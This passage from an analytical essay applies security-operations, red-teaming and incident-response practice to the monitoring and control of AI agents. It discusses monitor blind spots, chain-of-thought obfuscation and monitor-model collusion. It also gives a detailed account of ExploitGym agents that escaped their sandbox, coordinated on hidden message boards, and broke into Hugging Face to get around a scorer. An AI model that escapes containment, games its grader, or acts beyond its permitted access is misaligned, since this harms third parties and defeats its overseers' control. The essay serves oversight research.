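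OpenAI seems to have avoided the overload that SOCs suffer from. Even if "tens of millions" means only 20 million sessions, 1,000 moderate alerts is a rate of 0.005%, and many of those alerts came from tests. But a low number of alerts is only good if the monitor still catches the serious sessions. A developer can always reduce alerts by requiring stronger evidence, and the monitor will then usually miss more real cases.

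### Which parts of a SOC carry over

Logging carries over most easily, and the other steps depend on it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check.

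Security teams also keep logs for a while because analysts can detect some attacks only by connecting many small events. Anthropic now intends to keep 30 days of data for its most capable models, partly for this reason.

Escalation and staffing need little change either. OpenAI sends alerts to named teams, one of which already handles security incidents. The human errors are also familiar from security operations centres. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use too long.

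Severity grades are also useful, but they may need a different basis. When ranking incidents, respondents to Lemon's survey most often gave top priority to the potential impact on the business. By that standard, an agent's attempt to delete the backups is not serious if it fails for lack of permission. But it may be one of the developer's most important alerts of the year, because every copy of the model shares the tendency and some copies will have the permission.

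Rules for detecting known attacks work poorly for monitoring model behaviour, though a few still work, such as a rule against emailing out bank details. A newly trained model may misbehave in a way that no earlier model did, so a list of past AI incidents covers less of the problem than a list of attackers' usual tools does in cybersecurity.

A baseline of normal activity is even harder to transfer to AI agents. A clerk's account does much the same thing every week, whereas an agent may repair a program in the morning and reorganise a database in the afternoon. Deleting 10,000 files could be part of the agent's task in one session but disastrous in the next. Google DeepMind's Four Flynn told Fortune that a monitor should have a baseline of an agent's normal behaviour for any given task in any workflow. Retraining can also change what is normal, since a new version may use different tools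 or take more steps to do the same work.

OpenAI's approach largely avoids the need for a baseline by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request. This is probably the best available substitute, but it relies on judgement rather than measurement. For example, if a user asks an agent to "clean up" a folder, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the agent should have deleted the old drafts.

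"False positive" also means something different when the monitor is watching a model. If a SOC analyst finds that an employee deleted a database by accident, she can usually close the alert, because there is no intruder. If an AI agent deletes a database by accident, that is the kind of failure the monitor is supposed to find. A developer that copied a SOC's habits too closely could end up tuning its monitor to ignore most of the problems Google DeepMind found.

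Speed is another difficulty. In Lemon's survey, 40% of organisations typically responded to a confirmed threat within minutes and 38% within hours. OpenAI's half-hour compares reasonably well with those times, but it starts when the session ends. If an agent works for ten hours and deletes something in the first, the review comes more than nine hours after the deletion. Live monitors such as Google DeepMind's can intervene sooner, but their false alarms interrupt people's work.

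### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and these monitors rely on reading that text, known as a chain of thought. A SOC has no equivalent source. An analyst who sees a clerk open a thousand customer records has to guess the reason, but a monitor may find a sentence where the agent says it is about to ignore a restriction because the task is otherwise impossible.

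Monitoring a model's chain of thought only helps if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that current reasoning models are poor at controlling their chains of thought, even when told that someone is monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but every model's control decreased when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI warns that future models may be able to deliberately reshape or obscure their reasoning.

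Training could also accidentally make this source less reliable, since a model rewarded or penalised for its written reasoning may learn to keep signs of bad behaviour out of it. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but discovered in 2026 that configuration mistakes had introduced it into a fraction of its training runs. An unchanged monitor may therefore work less well on a new version of a model than it did on the previous one.

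### When the monitor shares the model's faults

OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, as the monitor, and some of the agents it watched were closely related to it. Developers monitor models because they don't fully trust them, which raises the question of why they should trust a model to do the monitoring. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says "the entire oversight architecture breaks" if a monitor won't flag failures because it is protecting its peer.

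OpenAI's staff accept this concern and say the company should measure it. They reply that several monitors, including older models, check every session. They also argue that the most capable model is the best monitor for now, because most of the misbehaviour they see comes from agents fixated on completing a task or appearing to complete it. Such an agent has no particular reason to want another agent's misconduct to stay hidden.

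Anthropic has looked for such collusion. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, choosing a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that did not rely on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. In a separate test, they checked whether Mythos Preview, acting as a monitor, would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. They saw nothing worrying, but the test was small, the scenarios were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading.

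These replies are fairly convincing about deliberate protection, at least for the models of early 2026, but less so about honest mistakes that the agent and the monitor share. If training has led a model to treat a certain shortcut as acceptable, a copy acting as its monitor may fail to flag it. But the monitor has different instructions and no task of its own to finish, which should help.

Older models help only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors learned the same blind spot from similar training data, they may do little better than one, like the two copies of one model that approve the same bad payment. A monitor from another company might be more independent, but the developer would have to show its most sensitive work to an outsider.

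### How much "no severe alerts" tells us

OpenAI's most reassuring result is that no real session triggered the highest severity level. How reassuring this is depends on the monitor's detection rate. If there were k serious sessions and the monitor had a chance d of catching each one independently, the chance of no alerts would be (1 − d)ᵏ. The table gives the largest number of serious sessions that would still leave at least a 5% chance of no alerts.

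| Detection rate | Serious sessions that silence can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | Any number |

OpenAI does not claim to know which row it is in, and says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. It reports that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, but employees report what they notice, so those cases were probably among the easier ones. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which agents tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects.

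Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would show whether monitoring had missed failures only if those failures were common. A small sample, like a modest round of tests, is likely to miss rare ones.

A better method is to plant sessions that are known to be bad and count how many reach a reviewer. Anthropic mixed five such sessions into a day of real traffic, and its later filtering stage forwarded four. That is encouraging, but with only five sessions the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. On larger sets of artificial examples, the monitor that reads only the latest output caught between 72% and 97%. The other monitor caught five of seven real sessions that staff had picked out for reckless or insecure behaviour. Anthropic adds that the monitors could catch very few bad sessions if a model knew their particular weaknesses.

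Anthropic also argues that a model inclined to attack would probably do so more than once, which gives the monitor several chances to detect it. Even with a detection rate of 50%, five attempts would produce at least one alert 97% of the time. This argument works if the misses are independent, but it fails if all five attempts fall into the same blind spot, in which case the bottom row of the table applies.

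A lack of alerts can mean that logging is switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic disabled the filters on dangerous biology requests for outside contractors and stopped the system from logging what those filters would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges passed through in that time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic later searched the saved transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A weekly test request designed to trigger the filters would have exposed the fault within days, because no alert would have arrived.

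## Red teams: testing an organisation and testing a model

A weekly test request checks whether one filter still raises an alert. A security red team tests a whole organisation in much the same way, by staging an attack to see who notices, how quickly, and what they do. "AI red teaming" takes its name from this practice, but it usually examines a model's outputs. A company can therefore do a lot of AI red teaming without learning whether its staff would notice a misbehaving model or could stop it.

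### A red-team engagement from start to finish

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how banks and other financial firms in Europe should run these tests. An EU regulation requires some firms to undergo them, and others volunteer.

Suppose a bank is due for a test. It first chooses the functions it can't do without, such as payments, and lists the systems behind them. For each system it sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers, such as gaining the ability to alter a payment. The bank also hires the testers and a separate company that studies who might attack it and how. These preparations can take up to six months.

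Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, aren't told, because the bank wants to see how they behave on an ordinary working day. The control team and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may do and whom they must keep informed. For example, testers may not bribe or threaten staff, or deliberately interrupt the bank's critical services. The control team can halt the test at any time, and its members are senior enough to stop a colleague from reporting the simulated attack to the police.

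The testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, copying the methods of the criminals or foreign states most likely to target it. If the defences hold them up for too long, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, and everyone records that they had help. Without leg-ups, a bank whose outer defences held would learn nothing about the security of its internal systems.

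Afterwards, the testers have four weeks to report which routes worked, which failed and why. The defenders write their own report, comparing what they saw in their logs with each step of the attack. The two teams then go through the attack together and discuss what else the testers could have done. The bank finishes with a summary and a repair plan, but no pass or fail mark. Because these tests are expensive, the ECB treats one every three years as normal. The bank therefore has to check individual repairs itself between tests.

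A penetration test is narrower. It looks for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time, and doesn't show how the whole organisation would cope with an attack.

| | Penetration test | Security red team | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Technical weaknesses, often in one system | How well an organisation prevents, notices and stops an attack | Usually the outputs of a model or AI product |
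| Role of the defenders | Usually small | Central, and they get no warning | Usually none |
| Typical result | A list of weaknesses to repair | A timeline of the attack and the response | Examples of requests that led to harmful outputs |

### What the defenders' reaction reveals

CISA's two tests of August 2026 show why the defenders matter. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that the red team got into the email of the government organisation's security staff and watched them receive low- and medium-severity alerts about the intrusion without acting on them. A penetration test would have found the technical weaknesses, but not the staff's failure to respond.

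At the water utility, the defenders isolated the first three computers so quickly that the red team had to change its plan. The utility's contacts then gave the red team a computer with the access it would have had if nobody had noticed, which was effectively a leg-up. The red team got much further before the defenders caught it again near the industrial control systems. Both organisations also lacked a way to cancel stolen access tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in.

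In an earlier CISA test, an organisation with a "mature cyber posture" never detected the red team, according to the American Hospital Association's *Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023). OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* explains that the red team tried to stay hidden in one phase and to provoke a response in the other. Nobody reacted even to the provocation. Some of the organisation's maturity was real, since multi-factor authentication kept the red team out of one sensitive system. This is a single case, and "mature" was CISA's description rather than a formal level. But it suggests that an organisation can have good defences on paper, and even in its technology, without anyone monitoring them properly.

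The organisation could also act on the result. After the secret phase of a similar exercise at a federal agency, CISA (2024) worked directly with the defenders to improve how they detect and hunt for intruders.

### The argument about AI red teaming

Khlaaf objected to the borrowed name in 2023, arguing that probing a language model for harmful outputs explores the harms it might cause but doesn't measure how ready it is to resist an attack. Khlaaf preferred "boundary or stress testing", engineers' terms for trying unusual inputs to find unknown failures. The name matters because customers may assume that a "red-teamed" model has been through something as rigorous as the bank's test.

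*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises that companies and others had made public. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at the hacker conference DEF CON. They had little in common. Some had one round of testing and others several. The testers could be invited experts, members of the public or other language models. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Only three of the six led to the publication of specific examples of bad behaviour.

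Developers often left the target vague, hoping testers would explore widely, but some testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, and harder kinds may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They acknowledged that companies might be doing better work in private. The cases are now old, and some developers have since become more open. Anthropic, for instance, publishes how often attacks on its models succeed, with and without safeguards.

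Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming also starts too late and covers too little. In their account, red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone acted on it. The Prussian army's war game of 1812 used red pieces for the enemy, and later military red teams were meant to question everyone else's assumptions. But AI red teams mostly test finished models, and neglect how a model interacts with its users and the software around it.

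They would keep this model-level testing but add "macro-level" red teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the water utility, such a team would have asked whether the complaints agent needed bank details at all, before anyone had chosen a model. Asking that could prevent more harm than months of testing with clever prompts. But red teaming this broad is hard to distinguish from good risk management in general, and its breadth makes it difficult to schedule, fund or grade.

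Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want to merge the two practices instead. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, they call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of security red teaming and cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described the stage at which the two sides agree on scope and rules. A team that tests only the model or only the ordinary software is not imitating a real attacker, who will use whichever part of a system is weakest.

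Sinha and colleagues also think the security field has better practices for handling what a test finds. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed the weakness. Google later released models with the same weakness, which better coordination might have prevented. Sinha and colleagues argue that security practices are useful even if AI faults can't be patched, which is the usual objection, because the security industry has lived with such faults before. One example is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors. The industry blocks known attacks and adds layers of protection against the rest.

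Opponents of a merger argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want to create separate centres for reporting AI flaws, and they worry that cybersecurity rules would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues have the stronger argument where there is an attacker. But their main reason, that attackers ignore the line between AI and ordinary software, does not apply when a customer is asking about a bill. They compare a misaligned model to an insider, but they wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, that is no longer a good reason to put off dealing with failures that no attacker provoked. They also concede that when a failure emerges only in rare situations, it is often unclear how a red team should look for it.

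### Microsoft's account of 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team is one example of how the two practices can be merged. The company set it up in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security weaknesses and ways to fool older kinds of AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that by October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including bare models as well as assistants and other applications built on them. The team devoted a growing share of its work to finding harmful content rather than security weaknesses.

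The team describes every finding under five headings: the system, the actor, the techniques used, the weakness, and the impact. It usually starts from the impact and works backwards. For an assistant that summarises email, the team might start with a user clicking a malicious link, then work out how that could happen. The team leaves the repairs to the product's own developers.

The "actor" can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. This differs substantially from security practice, because the same team can also test for failures that nobody provokes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it, and they complain that most AI safety research assumes a hostile user. In some operations, the testers played people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative, and examined how a chatbot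 replied over a long conversation.

Several of the team's lessons would be familiar to a security red team. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and attacks on the whole system are usually more effective than attacks on the model alone. No system will ever be completely secure, so the realistic aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth.

Other lessons are particular to AI. Larger models were generally better at following instructions, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to manipulate. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can compare many models on a known harm, while a red team can discover harms that no benchmark covers yet. Software can send thousands of variations of a request and score the answers, but it scores them poorly in fields such as medicine, where the team relied on human experts. Reassuringly,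 when the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in four languages, the safety training, which Microsoft had done only in English, carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

The test of an image generator for gender stereotypes shows how the method works when the actor is an average user rather than an attacker. The testers wrote requests that mentioned people without giving their sex, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. A single picture of a female secretary and a male boss would not show a stereotype, because the generator has to draw each person as a man or a woman. The team therefore ran each request 50 times and counted the results. If 46 of the 50 pictures had shown a woman as the secretary, the true share for that request would probably lie between about 81% and 98%, which would be clear evidence of a stereotype.

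This gives a rate, which a single successful attack does not, but only for requests that the testers wrote. To learn how often customers see such pictures, Microsoft would also need to know what customers ask for. Bullwinkel and colleagues also do not report whether the products they tested went on to cause fewer problems than others, so their account is better evidence about how to run a red team than about how much red teaming helps.

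### Why a list of attacks is not a failure rate

Suppose the water utility hires testers for two weeks. They make 2,000 attempts to get other people's bank details out of the complaints agent, and 120 succeed. That 6% success rate depends on how skilled the testers were and where they chose to look, so it should not be reported as the agent's failure rate. Once the testers had found a trick that worked, they may have repeated it with small variations, like the testers in Feffer and colleagues' cases.

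Suppose also that the agent attaches the whole customer file by accident once in every 5,000 ordinary billing queries, and handles 1,000 of these a day. The supplier now retrains the model to resist the 120 successful attacks. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Successes when testers repeat the 120 attacks | 100 | 0 |
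| Successes when a new team makes 2,000 fresh attempts | 120 | 60 |
| Accidental disclosures in a year | 73 | 73 |

(Only 100 of the attacks work again before retraining because the model's outputs vary, and some of the original successes were lucky.)

The agent is still open to new attacks, and customers still receive each other's bank details about six times a month, but a report based on the top row would show the problem as solved. The testers could not have found the accident, however many attempts they made, because none of them sent a normal billing query.

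The list of attacks is still useful. It proves that certain failures are possible, and a criminal needs only one reliable attack. It can also help other developers test their models. One of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks for this purpose. But the number of attacks measures how hard the testers worked, so a model with twice as many recorded attacks would not necessarily be half as safe.

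### A failure that nobody thought to provoke

Testers can miss even a common failure if they never create the situation that causes it. For example, Anthropic's tests before release had not included security exercises with no permitted solution, and Claude models later attacked real systems during such exercises.

In Anthropic's later simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99). Anthropic needed someone to think of the situation, rather than millions of trials.

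The bank's testers know what to try because criminals have tried it on other banks. No criminal was involved here, and intelligence about criminals would not have suggested an impossible exercise. Majumdar and colleagues' broader kind of red teaming might have done better, because its testers look for ways a design could fail rather than for who would attack it. They could have asked what an agent will do when it can't finish its task within the rules. That question seems obvious after the event, and there must be many equally good ones that nobody has asked yet.

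One partial remedy is to vary situations systematically. Testers could take every task the agent performs and remove something it needs, such as a file, a permission or a clear instruction. Most combinations would reveal little, but a program can generate them, and testers don't have to guess which will matter. Sinha and colleagues similarly ask red teams to design tests for rare and unexpected behaviour, with changing conditions and an element of chance.

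### A finding made before retraining

Anyone can retest a patched program, such as Microsoft's video application, by repeating the original attack. Repeating an attack is a much weaker test of a retrained model. If the utility's supplier trains the model on the 120 attacks and sees no failures when it repeats them, the model may have learned to resist that kind of attack or only to recognise those examples. The supplier can find out which by keeping some of the attacks out of the training to use as tests, and by hiring new testers who haven't seen the list.

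A good test result can also become outdated, as happened when an update made Claude's desktop agent far easier to attack. The ECB's three-year testing interval suits a bank whose systems change gradually, but a developer that releases six updates a year would go through 18 versions in that time.

Feffer and colleagues therefore want every red team to state, among other things, which version of the model it tested, how the developer had fine-tuned it, which safeguards were switched on, and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise. A customer can't learn much about the model it is using today from a report without these details.

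Retesting also has to cover more than the original fault. Majumdar and colleagues say red teaming is only a performance unless organisations track each finding, fix it, and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems.

### Alignment audits and tests of ordinary use

An alignment audit looks for misalignment directly. The auditors examine what a model tends to do across many situations, including ones in which the user asks for nothing improper, rather than whether an attacker can make it misbehave. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's automated audits included about 2,600 investigations of each new Claude model.

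This adds breadth, because a team of people could not hold that many long conversations before every release. It also makes versions easier to compare, since each gets about the same amount of scrutiny. An audit can also check for a list of behaviours, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's expert testers to look for sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

But an audit shares some of a red team's limits. If 26 of the 2,600 investigations uncovered a lie, for example, that wouldn't mean the model lies to 1% of its users, because the investigators are trying to provoke lies. Someone also has to think of the situations to test, or train a model that can. Anthropic missed the impossible exercise even though it was already auditing its models.

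Tests of ordinary use come closer to measuring the rate. The water utility could switch off the agent's ability to send email and rerun 15,000 past billing queries. A short program would count the attachments that contain more than one account number. If the agent makes this mistake once in 5,000 queries, the utility would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It could repeat the test overnight whenever the supplier updates the model.

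The method works well here because the queries are typical and the mistake is easy to recognise. It would work less well for an agent with a new job, which has no past queries to replay, or for a chatbot whose bad advice only an expert would notice. Past queries also contain few attacks, so the utility would still need its red team. It should report the two tests separately, because the sum of 120 successful attacks and three accidental disclosures would be meaningless.

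### Using the security method on an AI agent

Much of the bank's procedure would work for the complaints agent with small changes. The utility would record the version of the model, its instructions and its permissions, and then set flags, such as a customer receiving someone else's bank details. It would choose testers who hadn't built the agent and promise not to take legal action against them if they kept to the rules. Sinha and colleagues found that the usage policies of leading AI companies often give researchers no such protection. The testers would report failed attempts as well as successful ones, and explain how they chose what to try, so that nobody would mistake their success rate for the agent's failure rate.

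The utility could also test its own staff, which AI red teaming usually leaves out. A small control team would secretly replace the agent with a simple program that imitates a malfunction. The program would start emailing out files of invented customer records, but only to the control team. The team would see how long it takes for someone to notice, whether that person knows who is allowed to switch the agent off, and whether switching it off ends its access. The last check is especially important because neither organisation in CISA's 2026 test could cancel a stolen access token, and an agent may hold several.

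In this drill, the utility decides what the program does, so it doesn't need to predict how a real model would fail. The result stays useful after the supplier retrains the model, until the utility changes its staff, its procedures or the systems the agent can reach.

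## Incident response when the model is the cause

A drill that simulates a malfunction tests whether staff can switch an agent off. In a real incident, someone first has to decide that the agent's behaviour is bad enough to justify stopping it. OpenAI's staff had to make that decision on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and let the agents continue.

### The response cycle

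The 2012 edition of the American guidance divided incident response into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. The 2025 revision (Nelson et al.) explains that incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and that a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

The revision therefore spreads the work across the whole organisation under six headings. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation. Detect covers finding incidents, Respond covers containing and eradicating them, and Recover covers the return to normal. Staff should often pass on lessons as soon as they learn them instead of saving them for a final review.

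The table applies this cycle to two incidents at the water utility, one with a thief and one without.

| Stage | A thief uses a clerk's password | The complaints agent emails out bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Keep logs and backups, and decide who may disable an account | Keep logs, and decide who may switch the agent off and who answers customers meanwhile |
| Detection | An alert about a strange login | An alert from a monitor, or a call from a puzzled customer |
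| Containment | Disable the account | Withdraw the agent's access to email |
| Eradication | Change the password and delete anything the thief installed | Block attachments with more than one account number, and ask the supplier to correct the model |
| Recovery | Restore damaged files from a clean backup | Replay past queries, then give the agent its access back |
| Learning | Find out how the thief got the password | Find out why the agent could open the whole file |

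Most of the second column carries over to the third with small changes, and containment may be easier, since the utility controls everything the agent can reach. Eradication is the exception. Staff can remove the thief's software, but the model will still tend to attach the wrong file until the supplier retrains it, and perhaps after that.

### Deployment corrections

What seems to be the first full adaptation of this cycle to the most advanced models came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*. They had found very little public work on what a developer should do once it has released a model and the model turns out to be dangerous. They list five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

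| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block people who misuse the model, or serve only approved customers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop the model from setting itself new goals |
| Limits on uses | Ban the model from high-stakes work, or cut off tools such as web browsing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers, or destroy it |

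Milder corrections matter because shutting down a model without warning could endanger people if a hospital or an energy company relies on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance, and to write contracts that allow for sudden restrictions. They also expect developers to hesitate to shut a model down, because doing so costs money and may send customers to a less careful competitor.

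Who should have the authority to act when a model causes an incident is an open question. Software should make some decisions without waiting for a person, where a person would be too slow. Many people could each have the power to stop the model, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to pause production.

One hypothetical case involves no attacker. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hijacks other customers' requests, and between 1 and 2 a.m. about 15% of all requests get irrelevant answers. Once customers have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except a few essential users. The security operations centre works out by 5 a.m. that something has hacked the requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down on her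 own authority. The company later cancels planned training and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model would do the same.

The framework covers only models that customers reach through an interface the developer controls. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had no customers. OpenAI never meant to release it, and only a few staff used it for research. Even so, much of what later happened matched the invented case, except for the team leader's decision.

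### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI was testing its models on the ExploitGym exercises, in which an agent must use a given flaw to break into a given program. To measure the models' full ability, the company ran them without the safeguards used in its products. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. However, the agents could fetch software from a shared package server, and they used that server to get out of the sandbox.

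| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note on the package server, asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the server | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
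| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents knocked the server out | Responders found the takeover, took the server offline and built a new one |
| 7–8 July | Agents got out through the new server and started new message boards | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | – | After Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
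| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and responders stopped the tests |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories and took many passwords and keys. According to OpenAI, they went from having access to a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customers.

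### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

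Many of the agents had an impossible exercise, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not get them into the program. Within hours of finding each other, they worked out how to produce the secret code that proves success in any exercise. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their records and reject a code obtained by cheating, so they spent most of their effort on fooling the scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

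OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so an agent could have got full marks by handing in the code. Hundreds of agents instead broke into another company to get around the check.

OpenAI gives a simpler account, in which the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. The difference affects prevention, because hiding the solutions more carefully wouldn't deter an agent that already has the code and wants to know how the scorer works. Wijk and colleagues give more evidence for their account, including messages and reasoning from many agents over several days.

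Hugging Face's defenders had no reason to expect an intruder who wanted to study the marking scheme of an exam.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network for openings. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents in the test were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

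OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish a real incident from a false alarm and from a "benign positive", which is real activity that someone has approved, such as a penetration test. The staff may have treated the scan as a benign positive. But in this exercise the agents had permission to attack only one program, not OpenAI's research network.

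Cost is unlikely to explain the decision to continue the test. O'Brien and colleagues worried about shutdowns that would hurt customers, but this model had no customers. Suppose that pausing the test for a day would have cost $100,000 in lost work, and that a break-in at another company costs $50 million. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 0.2 percentage points. These figures are invented, but the real ones would have to be very different to justify continuing.

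### A clean-up that treated the agents as intruders

The agents' activity made the server unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage for investigation, and cancelled the agents' credentials. They then built a new server, removed the password that new research tests would otherwise have shared, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

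This would have been a reasonable response to an outside intruder. Three early attempts to reach the internet through the new server failed, but agents got through at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the server came online.

Nelson and colleagues recommend several steps that might have helped. Responders should look for signs of the incident on other likely targets as well as the system already known to be affected, because a superficial search can let it continue unnoticed. They should fix the root causes before anyone uses a restored system again, then monitor that system to check that the repair was good enough.

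One root cause was the impossible exercises. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym exercises. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The responders of 5 July couldn't fairly be expected to have known this. But when tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with the budget to run for days. Many again had exercises they couldn't solve, so the clean-up could only last if the new server had no other flaw that a persistent agent might find.

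The other, more ordinary failure was that the most important fact about the incident didn't reach the people deciding what to do next. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July.

### Nine days without knowing

OpenAI found out about the break-in at Hugging Face nine days after it began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents did not cover this test.

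Some of the containment was luck. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an unrelated process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. Nobody seems to have suspected that OpenAI might be the source. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report attacks coming from the organisation's own systems, and to take such reports seriously. A company that runs powerful agents should also check what those agents were doing that week whenever a firm it deals with reports a break-in.

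The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of the machine beneath the package server. Agents running on a different research model also regained administrator access with key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server, which means the eradication was incomplete.

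The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

### Removing what a model has learned

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. The responders then blocked ExploitGym completely and began rebuilding the affected systems. A response to a criminal gang might have looked much the same, apart from the number of accounts.

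By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down and had locked away the weights, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also removed the available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting them.

OpenAI had a good reason to go this far, because rebuilding the server in early July had erased the agents' messages but left the weights unchanged. According to OpenAI, the agents that found a new way to pass messages on 8 July ran on a model it had trained while the earlier message board and the route to the internet existed. In one of the training runs behind that model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training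 had reinforced this behaviour, just as it had reinforced the forbidden shortcuts.

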